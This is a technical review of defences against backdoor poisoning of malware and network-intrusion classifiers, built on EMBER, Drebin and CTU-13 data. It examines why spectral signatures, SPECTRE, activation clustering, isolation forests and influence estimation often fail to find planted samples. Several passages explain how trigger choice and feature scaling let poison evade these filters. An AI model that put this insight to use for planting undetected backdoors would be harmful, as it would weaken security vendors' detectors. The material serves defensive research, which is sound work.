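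Attributions look more promising. A feature that the model barely uses gets a SHAP value near zero, so most of the irrelevant variation among host files disappears, while a trigger the model relies on should stand out across all the poisoned files. Of the substitutes from the trees, attributions are the closest to amplification. They should work best for rare-value triggers, since clean files that share a blended trigger's values will tend to have similar attributions for them.

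An attribution also depends on how the defender calculates it. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines two versions of SHAP on Windows malware data. To estimate a feature's contribution, SHAP fills in values for features it treats as unknown. The conditional version picks values that fit the known ones, while the interventional version ignores the relationships between features. In EMBER 2018, several groups of features carry much the same information (byte counts and string statistics, for example), so the conditional version spreads the credit for one feature over all the related groups, including some the classifier never uses. In EMBER2024, the paper finds that interactions between groups distort the interventional version instead. For the same model and files, a trigger could therefore appear as a few large values in one calculation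 and as many small ones in another.

A detector for connected household and industrial devices does use attributions to find tampering. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the SHAP values of clean network traffic. It then tests whether the autoencoder can recognise traffic that an attacker has altered to evade detection. This differs from finding planted training files because the alterations occur after training and the defender starts with data known to be clean. I found no test of clustering by attributions on a poisoned malware training set either.

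### Tracing a prediction back to its training files

Influence estimation starts from a chosen target file and estimates how much each training file raised or lowered the model's loss on that target. It doesn't need a representation that separates the poison on its own. A vendor who has found malware that the detector missed could use it as the target and look for benign training files that made the malware look benign.

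Brophy and colleagues adapted several such methods to boosted trees. One of them, BoostIn, goes through the trees in order. When a training file and the target share a leaf, it estimates how much the training file changed the leaf's value and how that change affected the target's loss. When they don't share a leaf, the influence in that tree is zero. In the three-tree example, malware with the trigger would share leaf 4 of tree 2 with both poisoned programs, whatever else it had in common with them. BoostIn uses this part of the leaf vector, where the trigger matters, and differences in the other trees don't obscure the match. It is also more than 10,000 times as fast as an earlier method.

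Before deployment, though, a vendor has no such target. It can instead measure influence on a set of ordinary files, an approach Brophy and colleagues used to find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the training labels, ranked the training examples by how much each harmed predictions on a validation set, and counted the wrong labels among the top 5% to 30%. Across 22 datasets and four implementations of boosted trees, BoostIn found about as many as a simple baseline that checks the examples with the highest loss first. None of the paper's five evaluations involves a backdoor, but neither ranking is likely to put clean-label poison near the top, because its labels are correct and it leaves predictions on ordinary files almost unchanged.

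Even with the right target, the estimates are biased in the attacker's favour, because a training file that the model already fits well has little effect on a leaf's number. By BoostIn's formula, a benign file to which the model assigns a 2% probability of malware changes the number by about a twenty-fifth as much as a benign file in the same leaf at 50%. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this a low-loss penalty and rescales the estimates to correct for it. It reports improvements, often of a factor of ten or more, both in attacks and in ordinary use.

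BoostIn also assumes that removing a training file would not change the splits. But the planted files may be the reason a tree tests the trigger feature at all, and the estimate omits that effect. Deleting one file and retraining, known as leave-one-out, lets the splits change, but 5,999 of 6,000 planted files would still be there to produce the same split. Brophy and colleagues found that leave-one-out was good at picking the single most influential example but poor at picking groups. On average, removing its top two examples raised the target's loss less than removing only the first.

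If a vendor finds the planted files, removing their effect is comparatively easy. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add and delete training data without rebuilding the model. In one experiment, adding records with a trigger gave an attack success rate of 100%. Deleting those records, which the experimenters could already identify, returned the rate to the level of a clean model.

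### A neural network as a stand-in

A vendor could also train a neural network on the same data just to filter it, remove the samples whose hidden-layer activations look suspicious, and train the trees on the rest. This gives the filter a real latent representation to examine, and the extra training is practical because security models tend to be small.

The 2024 paper by Severi and colleagues concludes from the 2020 experiments that the image filters are ineffective outside a model's representation space. Those experiments don't show that the filters would have worked inside it, because Severi and colleagues ran the filters on 32 raw features even when the detector was a neural network with hidden layers to examine.

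The network may also fail to learn the backdoor that the trees learn. If so, it would contain no backdoor to make its hidden layer separate the poisoned files from the clean ones.

The 2020 experiments answer part of this, because they took triggers designed against one type of model and planted them in the training data of the other. With 1% of the training set poisoned, a 16-feature trigger designed on the network reduced LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger by about 82 percentage points. A defender needs transfer from trees to network, and this also occurred. With only features that can be altered in a real program, a trigger designed on LightGBM had a success rate of about 43% against the network, compared with 45% for the reverse.

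XGBoost, which builds sets of decision trees, also learns backdoors in other kinds of tabular data. Tajalli and colleagues designed triggers on TabNet, a neural network for tables. With 1% of the data poisoned, those triggers had success rates above 93% against XGBoost on all five datasets. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter and colleagues found that XGBoost learned nearly all the triggers they had used against neural networks. The main exception was a clean-label attack on forest-cover data, which one of the networks also learned slowly.

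The network will usually learn something of the trigger, but perhaps not enough for a filter to detect. Severi and colleagues found their network harder to attack than LightGBM and much more sensitive to the size of the trigger. The attack success rate on the network was about 95% with 32 features and 99% with 128, whereas 8 features were enough to attack the trees. An attacker who targets the trees with a small trigger may therefore leave only a weak backdoor in the network, and on images, spectral signatures performed worst against weak backdoors.

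A direct test would use a network to filter the training data, retrain the trees on what remains, and measure the attack success rate again. Pleiter and colleagues trained both TabNet, a network, and XGBoost, a tree model, on the same poisoned data, but they ran spectral signatures only on TabNet and didn't check whether removing the suspected samples would have protected XGBoost.

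## Does a neural network trained on tabular features separate the poison?

A vendor that filters with a stand-in network relies on its hidden layers to separate poisoned files from clean ones, as they do in image networks. In a test on network traffic, the hidden layer of a small network gave the filters almost no usable signal. Tests on larger networks for tabular data had mixed results. So a hidden layer alone isn't enough, and finding out what else the filters need requires comparing these results.

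### A small network on botnet traffic

Severi and colleagues presented a shorter version of their mitigation paper at the IEEE Military Communications Conference in October 2025. It includes tests of spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering on a fully connected network, the simplest kind, in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The filters ran on the network's internal representation, as their inventors intended, whereas in the 2020 experiments they could use only input features.

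The data are network traffic rather than malware files, but they have the same tabular form. They come from CTU-13, a public collection of botnet traffic, and the task is to recognise the Neris botnet. The researchers cut the traffic logs into 30-second windows and summarise each in about 1,100 numbers, such as connection counts by protocol and the smallest, average and largest number of bytes sent. Like an EMBER row, each summary mixes counts with sizes. The attack is also clean-label, and the trigger lies in features that strongly influence the detector's output.

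There were 714 poisoned samples at a poison rate of 0.5% and 7,152 at 5%, which implies about 143,000 samples in all. Removing 1,000 samples at random would catch about 5 poisoned ones at the 0.5% rate and 50 at the 5% rate. The table lists these chance levels beside the mean results over five trials. A dash means SPECTRE failed to complete in at least four of the five trials.

| Samples removed | Chance, 0.5% poison | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Chance, 5% poison | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
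|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 20 | 21.2 | 32.0 |
| 600 | 3 | 2.8 | – | 30 | 31.4 | – |
| 800 | 4 | 4.0 | – | 40 | 43.0 | – |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.8 | – | 50 | 54.4 | – |

With 1,000 removals, spectral signatures had a lift of 0.96 at the lower poison rate and 1.09 at the higher one. At the higher rate, the filter removed an average of 54.4 poisoned samples, which is consistent with chance because the average of five random removals would usually fall between about 44 and 56. Severi and colleagues don't say whether the poison rates refer to the whole training set or only to its benign part. If they refer to the whole set and the filter searched only the benign part, the poison was denser there, so the true chance levels were higher and the filter did worse than random removal.

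The 5% test removed only 1,000 samples, whereas Tran and colleagues' rule is to remove 1.5 times as many as the attacker planted, which would be 10,728 here. This capped poison recall at 14% and tested only the top of the ranking. But the poison should be at the top if it sets the direction of greatest variation. About one in twenty of the removed samples was poisoned, compared with just over half of the removed images in the worst of the image runs.

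The filter caught about as many poisoned samples as random removal would. If those samples had gathered near the middle of the class, it would have caught fewer. They seem instead to have been scattered along the top direction much as the clean samples were, which is what you'd expect if the trigger moved each one only a little from its host traffic.

SPECTRE did somewhat better while it ran. It rescales the data using estimates of the mean and covariance that outliers can't easily distort, so a large but harmless source of variation is less likely to set the top direction. At 5% poison, 32 of the first 400 samples it removed were poisoned, 1.6 times the 20 expected by chance. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so the hidden layer did carry some trace of the trigger. SPECTRE was still useless as a defence, because it caught only 32 of the 7,152 poisoned samples, a recall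 of 0.4%. The failures began at 600 removals for both poison rates, and the paper gives no reason for them.

Activation clustering did no better. Severi and colleagues applied 2-means to the last hidden layer at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, with two ways of choosing the trigger's features, and the method never identified the poison. It kept producing small suspicious clusters of 20 to 100 samples, although the attacks planted from roughly 140 to more than 7,000.

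Clusters that small suggest a few extreme samples. By the rough condition given earlier, 2-means splits off 50 of 143,000 samples, instead of halving the class, only if those 50 lie more than 40 standard deviations from the rest. Traffic data could plausibly contain such rows, since a large download moves far more data than a routine query, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't describe what was in the clusters. A defender who used Chen and colleagues' size test would treat the tiny cluster as suspect, delete a few dozen odd windows and keep the poison.

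The low poison rates alone made this a hard test, since Chen and colleagues had tried the method only at 10% and above. Under the same condition, the poisoned group has to lie about 3.7 standard deviations from the clean group at 5% poison, and about 25 at 0.1%.

The network probably did learn the backdoor, so there was something to find. In the same paper's test of Selective Amnesia, the network classified about 65% of the triggered botnet traffic as benign before the researchers applied the defence. Poisoning may not account for all of that, because one of the paper's triggers can also fool a network trained without poison. The other studies have the same complication, and it may matter more than the size of the network.

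### Two studies of tabular transformers disagree

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter and colleagues got the opposite result. They recorded the 64 values that enter TabNet's last fully connected layer, found the top singular vector, and plotted how strongly each training sample aligned with it. In most cases the poisoned samples formed a visibly separate group. They concluded that spectral signatures was the best defence they tried, and expected SPECTRE to work too, though they didn't test it.

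The evidence is a set of histograms, with no poison recall or false-removal rate, so it can't be compared numerically with the CTU-13 table. The researchers also coloured in the poison, which makes the histograms easier to read. On the forest-cover data, one class with no poison had a histogram much like that of the poisoned class, so a defender without the colours might well have removed clean records from the unpoisoned class.

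The same filter, spectral signatures, failed to find or remove the poisoned records in more than 75% of cases when Tajalli and colleagues tested it against their attack, CatBack. They gave the filter its usual advantages, telling it the poison rate (2% in the main test) and letting it remove 1.5 times that share. They also chose the attack settings they considered worst for the attacker. Scores in the clean classes usually looked like those in the poisoned class, so the filter removed just as many records from the clean classes, and accuracy on clean data fell.

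The two studies share several authors, and both include TabNet, the forest-cover data and HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from different laboratory practices. It can't come entirely from the architecture either. CatBack tested three networks (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, the last two also transformers for tables) on five datasets. If the "cases" are the fifteen combinations of network and dataset, more than 75% means at least twelve failures. SAINT and FT-Transformer account for only ten combinations, so at least two failures must have been on TabNet.

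| | CTU-13 tests | TabNet tests | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, fully connected | TabNet | TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer |
| Trigger | In features important to the detector | One to three features, with values or a combination absent from clean records | Small changes that can involve any feature and differ between records |
| Labels of the poisoned samples | Correct | Changed in most of the attacks | Changed |
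| Poison rate | 0.1% to 5% | Up to about 3% | 2% in the main test |
| Did the filters find the poison? | No | Usually | Usually not |

The poison rate explains little in this comparison. The 5% test on CTU-13 failed with more poison than most of the attacks on TabNet, and CatBack, at 2%, is in the same range as the TabNet attacks.

But the poisoning rate can mislead, because the filter's success depends on the poisoned share of the class it examines. In the forest-cover data the target class was small, with 6,075 training records out of roughly 370,000. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole set and relabels those records, the target class gains about 3,700 of them, and well over a third of it is then poison. At that share, a gap of about 2 standard deviations is enough to set the top direction. If only 0.5% of the class were poison, the gap would have to be about 14. In a malware dataset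 where half the records are benign, the same attack would poison a much smaller share of the benign class. Class size can't fully explain the separation, though, since Pleiter and colleagues also saw one on a loan dataset with only two classes.

The triggers differ more clearly. Those in the first TabNet tests were all rare-value triggers by the definition used here. Some used values outside the range found in clean data. Others combined three values that are each common, but the researchers checked that no clean record had all three. Either way, the poisoned records shared something that no clean record had. On the forest-cover data, the separation was weaker with common values than with out-of-range ones, and Pleiter and colleagues suspect that common values produce more ordinary activations.

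They then chose trigger values that are common within the target class, which brings the trigger closer to a blended one. Spectral signatures now mostly failed to separate the two groups, though the network and the method of analysis hadn't changed. On the forest-cover data the poison was still distinguishable, but a clean class looked just as suspicious.

CatBack's poisoned records have even less in common, and the filter needs poisoned samples to move together. The attack's changes keep a record close to the most common values in the data, and because they are added to the record's existing values, two poisoned records needn't end up with the same values. This also fits the exception, a small bank-marketing dataset where the attack depended most on larger changes and spectral signatures found most of the poison. When Tajalli and colleagues made the changes smaller, removing all of the poison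 became harder.

Whether the attacker controls the labels also matters, because a network, like boosted trees, learns little from samples it already gets right. If it gives a malicious sample a score of 3 and the attacker has labelled that sample benign, the error is 0.95, and training makes large changes to the weights until something outweighs the sample's own features. The trigger is the one thing that all such samples share, so its weight grows. A correctly labelled benign sample with a score of −3 has an error of only 0.05, so it changes the weights about a twentieth as much, and the trigger has no malicious features to outweigh.

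Results on TabNet are consistent with this. On the forest-cover data, Pleiter and colleagues needed 37 poisoned records for a successful attack when they changed the labels, and about 121 when they kept the correct labels. On HIGGS and the loan data, attacks with correct labels needed about twice the poison rate. However, wrong labels don't guarantee that a filter will succeed, since CatBack also uses them.

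### What a poisoned malware network does with a trigger

The evidence so far comes from data on traffic, forests and loans. For malware, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) studied poisoned networks in *PBP*, although they aimed to repair a network after training, not to filter its data. They trained the same four-layer network on EMBER features twice, once with clean data and once with data poisoned using a trigger from the 2020 attack. They then compared the activations that malware produced with and without the trigger.

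The analysis covered only the 20% of units in each layer that the backdoor depended on most, as measured by removing each unit. In the poisoned network, the trigger shifted the activations of these units substantially, and the shift grew from layer to layer, while in the clean network it was small. So a fairly shallow, fully connected malware network can develop a distinct internal response to a trigger.

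This is far from showing that a filter would work. Nguyen and colleagues chose the units using knowledge of the trigger, which a vendor doesn't have. A filter has to work with all the units at once, including the many that vary among clean files for ordinary reasons. The samples were also malware carrying the trigger, not the benign files that a filter would have to find. A push towards "benign" may do less to separate files that are already benign.

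The comparison with the clean network also has a weakness, because the units that matter most in one trained network may do a different job in another. A small shift at the same positions therefore doesn't mean that the trigger had little effect on the clean network. Nguyen and colleagues report that the clean network, trained without any poison, classified almost 90% of the triggered malware as benign, compared with about 99% for the poisoned network. By that comparison, poisoning added only around ten percentage points, and most of the attack's success came from values that an ordinary detector already treated as signs of benign software.

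This would make it harder for a filter to separate the planted files from clean ones. A network that already treats the trigger as evidence of benign software has little left to learn from the planted files. It can give the trigger slightly more weight along a direction it already uses to tell benign files from malware, but clean files with strongly benign features also lie far along that direction.

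In their Android experiment, by contrast, practically all of the trigger's effect comes from the poisoning. The experiment uses Drebin features and Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack whose trigger protects a single malware family. The trigger fooled a clean network in only 0.01% of cases, while attack success rates on poisoned networks were between 83% and almost 100%. The final layer's activations again moved a long way towards "benign".

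MNTD, which examines a finished model to detect whether it contains a backdoor, was less effective against Jigsaw Puzzle than against the 2020 attack. In earlier tests by Jigsaw Puzzle's inventors, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, MNTD scored below 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle and up to 0.919 against the 2020 attack, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores suggest that a strong backdoor can be hard to notice if it applies to only a few malware samples, but they don't predict how activation clustering would do, because MNTD evaluates whole models and can't identify the planted samples.

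### Is the shallow network to blame?

Severi and colleagues attribute the failure on CTU-13 to a structural difference between the representations of image networks and those of the small, fully connected networks common in security. This is plausible because an image network has to combine thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone, into a few useful patterns, and doing so removes much of the variation among images of the same class. A network that receives 1,100 meaningful statistics can classify well with far less processing, so the ordinary differences between benign samples may remain in its last hidden layer and keep λ, the largest natural variance, high. This would also help explain why SPECTRE, which reduces the influence of λ, did a little better.

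Their experiment can't establish this, though, because it differs from the image experiments by Tran and by Chen in several ways, any of which could have hidden the poison. The network was smaller, the data were tabular, the labels were correct and the poison rates were mostly lower.

Some other results also count against depth as the main cause. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* found that spectral signatures did badly on images when the poisoned images were correctly labeled. CatBack mostly escaped the filter in networks that aren't small and plain. The small, plain EMBER network in *PBP* had a clear internal response to the trigger.

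I think how a clean model reacts to the trigger may be a better predictor. Pleiter and colleagues use this to explain the one clear failure they had before they changed the trigger to suit the target class. On HIGGS, with the common-value trigger, a clean TabNet already put most triggered records in the target class, and in the poisoned TabNet the two groups overlapped. CatBack's trigger also moves a clean model's predictions to the target class, as do the EMBER trigger in most cases and at least one of the CTU-13 triggers, though not necessarily the one in the filter tests. If this is right, the filters depend on the network having to learn something new from the poison, and an attacker can avoid that by starting from features that already look benign. But the pattern comes from a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways and weren't designed to test it.

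The simplest test of the shallow-network explanation would be to keep the CTU-13 network and trigger but plant botnet traffic labelled as benign. If spectral signatures then detected the poison, a small fully connected network would be capable of separating it, and the correct labels would more likely explain the original failure. If the filter still failed, the next step would be to deepen the network and change nothing else. The reverse test would be to train a small fully connected network on Tran and colleagues' marked images. Testing the rival explanation would require triggers that are equally rare in the training data but differ in how often they cause errors in a clean network.

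Measuring the separation directly would also help. Researchers who plant the poison know which samples are poisoned, so they can calculate the gap |*D*| between the two groups and compare *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|² with λ to see whether the gap is too small or the natural variation too large. They could then use the same knowledge to train a linear classifier to tell poisoned activations from clean ones. If it did no better than chance on samples it hadn't seen, the layer would contain nothing for spectral signatures or SPECTRE to find. If it succeeded, the poison would be separable and the filters would be using the wrong direction. SPECTRE caught 32 poisoned samples where chance would give 20, which hints that the layer contains at least some signal.

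## How do mixed feature scales mislead filters on EMBER features?

A vendor without a usable hidden layer can run the filters directly on the EMBER rows, but EMBER's columns have no common scale, so their units affect what the filters remove. Images mostly avoid this problem because every pixel is a brightness on the same scale, usually 0 to 255.

### What the columns measure

*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* gives the smallest and largest values in each group of columns in version 2:

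| Group | Columns | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte shares | 256 | 0 | 0.99996 |
| Byte values with entropy | 256 | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Strings | 104 | 0 | 61,745,440 |
| General file information | 10 | 0 | 8,589,935,000 |
| Header | 62 | −2 | 4,294,967,300 |
| Sections | 255 | −4,294,967,300 | 6,167,139,300 |
| Imported functions | 1,280 | −882,858 | 83,917 |
| Exported functions | 128 | −2,288 | 308 |
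| Data directories | 30 | 0 | 4,294,967,300 |

Negative values occur because hashing adds some entries with a minus sign. The figure 4,294,967,300 is the largest number that fits in a 32-bit field, after rounding, so some files probably have header fields set to the maximum regardless of their real size.

Units also differ within a group. The ten general columns include both sizes in bytes and yes/no flags. Joyce and colleagues' sample version 3 record has a memory address of 5,368,709,120, a file size of 8,782,336 bytes and a section that makes up 0.013 of the file. EMBER2024 leaves out files above 100 MB, which caps the file-size column but not the addresses or timestamps.

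The byte columns hold shares instead of counts because, as Anderson and Roth explain, file size already has its own column. Most other columns keep their original units, which hardly affect a tree-based detector. Normalising the data changed LightGBM's accuracy from 93.63% to 93.51% in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) rescales EMBER features for its neural network, because networks are sensitive to scale. A vendor that uses LightGBM may therefore never have needed to rescale its data, and could easily give raw rows to a filter that needs rescaled ones.

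### Spectral signatures on file size and a flag

Suppose a benign class has only two features. File size averages 3 million bytes with a standard deviation of 5 million, and a flag shows whether a file is signed, as half of them are. The variances are 25 trillion and 0.25. If 2% of the class is poisoned and every poisoned file has the flag set, this adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5², or about 0.005, to the variance of the flag.

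The top singular vector is almost entirely file size. Its weight on the flag can't exceed about one ten-millionth, even if size and flag are perfectly correlated, so the spectral score is in effect the squared distance from the average size. The average is 3 million bytes, so no file can be further below it than that, but a 60 MB installer is 57 million bytes above it. The filter therefore removes the largest files, whether or not they carry the trigger.

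If the vendor records the same sizes in gigabytes, their standard deviation becomes 0.005 and the top direction is almost entirely the flag. The filter then gives size almost no weight, even though the files and the poison haven't changed.

In a full EMBER row, even file size may have little effect on the top direction, which would probably depend mostly on timestamps, memory addresses and overfilled header fields. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so timestamps that vary by a few years have a much larger standard deviation than the file sizes in this example.

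### Spectral signatures after standardising

Standardising subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every column has a variance of 1. Suppose again that 2% of the class is poisoned, and that the trigger has 17 features, as in the EMBER 2018 experiments by Utomo and colleagues. If the trigger shifts each feature by one standard deviation, |*D*|² is 17, and the poison adds

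$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 17 \approx 0.33$$

to the variance along its direction. A single ordinary column has a variance of 1.

Clean files also vary along the trigger's direction, so the total variance there is about 1.3 if the trigger's columns are unrelated in clean files. That would make it the top direction only if all the other columns were unrelated too, and many EMBER columns carry overlapping information. Two columns with a correlation of *r* have a variance of 1 + *r* along their shared direction, so a single pair with a correlation above about 0.3 has more variance than the trigger's direction. In the record that Joyce and colleagues print, the virtual size and the image size are both 8,880,128, and the size of the initialised data is 8,781,312. If these three columns were perfectly correlated, their shared direction would have a variance of 3.

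Larger shifts help only up to a point. Standardising sets each column's variance to 1, so the poison can contribute at most 17 across the 17 trigger columns, out of a total variance of 2,381 for the full row. Any natural direction with more than 0.7% of that total outranks the poison, however extreme the trigger's values are. The byte shares alone could provide such a direction. A file padded with zeros has smaller shares of most other bytes, so those columns should tend to move together. An average correlation of 0.07 among the 255 non-zero bytes would give their shared direction a variance of almost 19.

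These figures are derived rather than measured. The only measurements on standardised EMBER data come from Utomo and colleagues, who ran spectral signatures on only 32 selected features. Poison recall ranged from below 1% to almost 98%, depending largely on the trigger's values. They did not compare these results with results on unscaled data. Severi and colleagues mention no scaling where they describe their filters, which may partly explain why the two studies' spectral results differ.

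Putting features on a common scale isn't enough by itself to reveal the poison. Tran and colleagues couldn't find it in raw pixels, which already share a scale.

### Clustering

2-means and HDBSCAN both group files by distance, so both are sensitive to the units of each feature. Two poisoned files may agree on all 17 trigger features, but if their sizes differ by a megabyte, they are about a million units apart in the raw data, whereas a difference in a flag adds at most one unit. The clusters will therefore mostly contain files with similar sizes, timestamps or addresses.

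Standardising makes the columns count equally, but there are 2,381 of them. The squared distance between two unrelated clean files averages 2 per column, or 4,762 over the full row. For two poisoned files that share only the trigger, the average is 4,728. This 0.7% reduction is unlikely to create a dense region that HDBSCAN would detect, given how much distances between clean files vary.

Reducing each row to ten numbers first, as activation clustering does, doesn't avoid the problem. Common implementations of ICA keep the ten directions with the largest variance and then rescale them to equal variance, so which ten they keep depends on the features' units. In raw EMBER data, this reduction would probably discard the trigger's direction before the clustering began.

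### The isolation forest and long tails

Converting a feature from bytes to megabytes or standardising it doesn't affect an isolation forest, because a random cut a third of the way along the feature's range separates the same files before and after. Utomo and colleagues standardised the features for all three filters, but this can have affected only the results of spectral signatures and HDBSCAN.

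The shape of a column's distribution does matter. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most EMBER features have a very wide range and roughly follow a power law, with small values in most files and enormous values in a few. Suppose that in one column most files lie below 5,000, the trigger's value is 20,000, and 1% of clean files have values near a million. If a subsample contains none of those huge values, a cut in this column has a 75% chance of falling between 5,000 and 20,000, where it separates the poisoned files from nearly all the others. If the subsample contains even one, that chance drops to 1.5%, and the cut will almost certainly split off the huge clean files instead.

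Small subsamples give some protection against a single extreme file, because a subsample of 256 from a class of 100,000 will rarely include it. They don't protect against a tail that contains 1% of the class, since about 92% of such subsamples would include at least one of those files. The tree is also unlikely to cut the same column twice, because with 2,381 columns and at most eight cuts on a path, the chance that a given column is chosen even once is about 0.3%.

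### What each transformation repairs and hides

Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Clipping then moves any value beyond a chosen limit back to that limit. Ranking replaces each value with its position among all the files.

An invented column shows how differently the transformations treat the same trigger. Of its 100,000 benign files, 2% are poisoned and lie 20,000 above the average, while ordinary files have a standard deviation of 1,000. One clean file has a value of 61,745,440, the largest in EMBER's string group. The table shows how much variance the poisoned files and this clean file each add to the column, on a scale where a bell-shaped column has a variance of 1 after the same transformation. The clipping limit is three interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, as in Tian and colleagues' work.

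| Transformation | Ordinary files | Poison | The huge file | Poison across 17 such columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0035 |
| Robust scaling | 1 | 7.8 | 38,000 | 133 |
| Robust scaling and clipping | 1 | 0.44 | 0.0002 | 7.4 |
| Ranking | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.00003 | 1.0 |

Standardising does badly here because the one huge file raises the standard deviation to about 195,000. The trigger's shift, 20 times the ordinary spread, becomes a tenth of a standard deviation. Neural networks may have the same problem with scaled features. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* scaled the features for its models, and its network reached 50.5% accuracy when trained only on data directories, against 84.7% for LightGBM. The network also did worse on the header and general columns, though it did slightly better on the string columns, which have a long tail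 too. This is weak evidence that a stand-in network could miss a trigger in columns that the trees use well.

Robust scaling keeps the trigger far from the ordinary files, but the huge file is farther still and would determine the top direction in spectral signatures. Clipping fixes this and, in this example, gives the filter a good chance of finding the poison. Both methods fail on columns that are zero for more than three quarters of the files, as many of the hashed columns probably are. The quartiles and interquartile range of such a column are all zero, so robust scaling would divide by zero and clipping would turn every value into zero, including the trigger's.

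Ranking spreads out crowded values, so it can reveal a moderate shift that a long tail would hide. But it also flattens rare extremes, because no ranked value can be farther from the middle than half the range, or about 1.7 standard deviations. Even 17 extreme trigger values therefore add a variance of only 1.0. Ranking hurts the isolation forest even more, because it removes the empty space around the poisoned files, leaving a gap of about 1% of the range between them and the highest ordinary files.

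Whitening rotates and rescales overlapping columns until the data has the same variance in every direction. This can expose a trigger that breaks a relationship between columns. For example, if two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.99, a trigger could raise one by a standard deviation and lower the other by the same amount. With 2% poison, this adds 0.04 to the variance before whitening and 3.9 afterwards. A trigger that raises both columns becomes slightly harder to see, because clean files already vary that way.

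However, if the vendor calculates the whitening from the poisoned class, every direction, including the poison's, ends up with a variance of 1, and spectral signatures has no top direction to find. SPECTRE's outlier-resistant estimates avoid this, but on EMBER they would require about 2.8 million variances and covariances, and a few harmless files in which two near-duplicate columns differ would get enormous scores. There seems to be no published test of whitening as a poison filter on EMBER.

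Tian and colleagues tested a different treatment, which they call subspace compression. They clip long tails, divide the byte columns into 100 equal intervals, and merge thinly populated ranges of values into their neighbours. Their model trains on the compressed data too, so an attacker has fewer rare values to use. Before compression, 30 poisoned files let nearly all malware with the trigger past the network, but afterwards such small numbers no longer worked. The network's false-positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%, which is a lot for a detector that needs to stay below 0.1%.

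The isolation forest's results also changed. On the original features, it removed 6,839 clean files and none of the 30 poisoned ones. Random removal at that rate would have caught fewer than one, so this result is weak evidence of how well the forest works. After compression, with 2,000 files poisoned, it caught 1,862 of them, about 1.4 times as many as random removal of the same number of files would have caught. It also removed 206,043 clean files, about 69% of the benign class. Retraining on the remaining files raised the detection of malware with the trigger from 41% to 96%, but overall accuracy on clean data fell from 99% to 88%. Activation clustering did not benefit from compression. It caught 6 of the 2,000 poisoned files and removed 14,878 clean ones.

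If a vendor compresses the data only for the filter and trains LightGBM on the original columns, the model would lose the protection that compression gives it. The compression might also hide a trigger from the filter that the trees can still learn.

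## Why does poison stay hidden in sparse binary vectors such as Drebin's?

Each of Drebin's columns records only whether an app has a feature, so there are no units to distort a filter's results. But no trigger value can be extreme either, so only the combination of values can be unusual. If half of all apps request each of thirty permissions, and request them independently, only about one app in a billion would request all thirty. A planted app that does so is very unusual, but each of its columns looks ordinary, and none of the three filters searches directly for unusual combinations.

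Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* that research on Android malware almost universally uses binary vectors. The benchmark used in *DeepTrust* (2025) has 1,461,078 columns for each app.

### Spectral signatures and a popular library

A binary feature present in a share *q* of the apps has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of the apps have the feature, and is about 0.001 when one app in a thousand has it.

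Suppose the trigger consists of thirty permissions, each already present in half of the clean apps. Every planted app has all thirty, so its average in each of these columns is 1 instead of 0.5, and |*D*|² is 30 × 0.5², or 7.5. If 2% of the benign class is poisoned, the poison adds

$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 7.5 \approx 0.15$$

to the variance along its direction. A single one of those permissions has a variance of 0.25 without any poison.

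Now suppose that 30% of the clean apps include the same advertising library, and that the library gives an app 200 features, such as component names and network addresses. These features always occur together, so their variances add up along one shared direction:

$$200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42$$

That is almost 300 times what the poison adds, so the top singular vector aligns with the library's features. An app with the library gets a spectral score of about 98, and an app without it about 18. A filter that removes the top 3% of the class therefore removes only apps with the library. The lift is about 1 unless the attacker favoured or avoided such apps.

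Rarer trigger features would help the filter only a little. If no clean app had any of the thirty, |*D*|² would reach its maximum of 30, one for each feature, because the average of a binary column can't shift by more than 1. The poison would then add 0.59 at a 2% share, and only 7.5 even if half of the class were poisoned. Numeric columns don't have this limit on the shift, so one extreme value can make up for a small number of poisoned files.

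Standardising the columns doesn't solve this, because it magnifies rare features. A string that only one of 100,000 apps contains has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so after standardising, that app lies more than 300 standard deviations from the mean. An app with 100 such strings alone creates a direction with a variance of 100, whereas the variance from a trigger of thirty features can't exceed 30. Such apps are probably common. Tian and colleagues extracted every Drebin feature from a newer collection of apps and got about 2.4 million columns, 94% of them names of app components. Developers choose these names, and every screen of an app can have its own. The direction with the most variance could therefore come from one harmless app with a hundred screens.

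### What a random cut isolates

An isolation forest can split a binary column in only one way, between the apps that have the feature and those that don't. How much this split isolates an app depends on how many others in the subsample share the feature.

If 1% of apps have a feature, a subsample of 256 will usually contain two or three of them. A cut on that column separates those apps from the rest, and one or two more cuts isolate each of them. But a cut on a permission that half of the apps request leaves a planted app among about 127 others. Isolating it would take about eight such cuts, which is the usual depth limit, and an ordinary app would need about as many.

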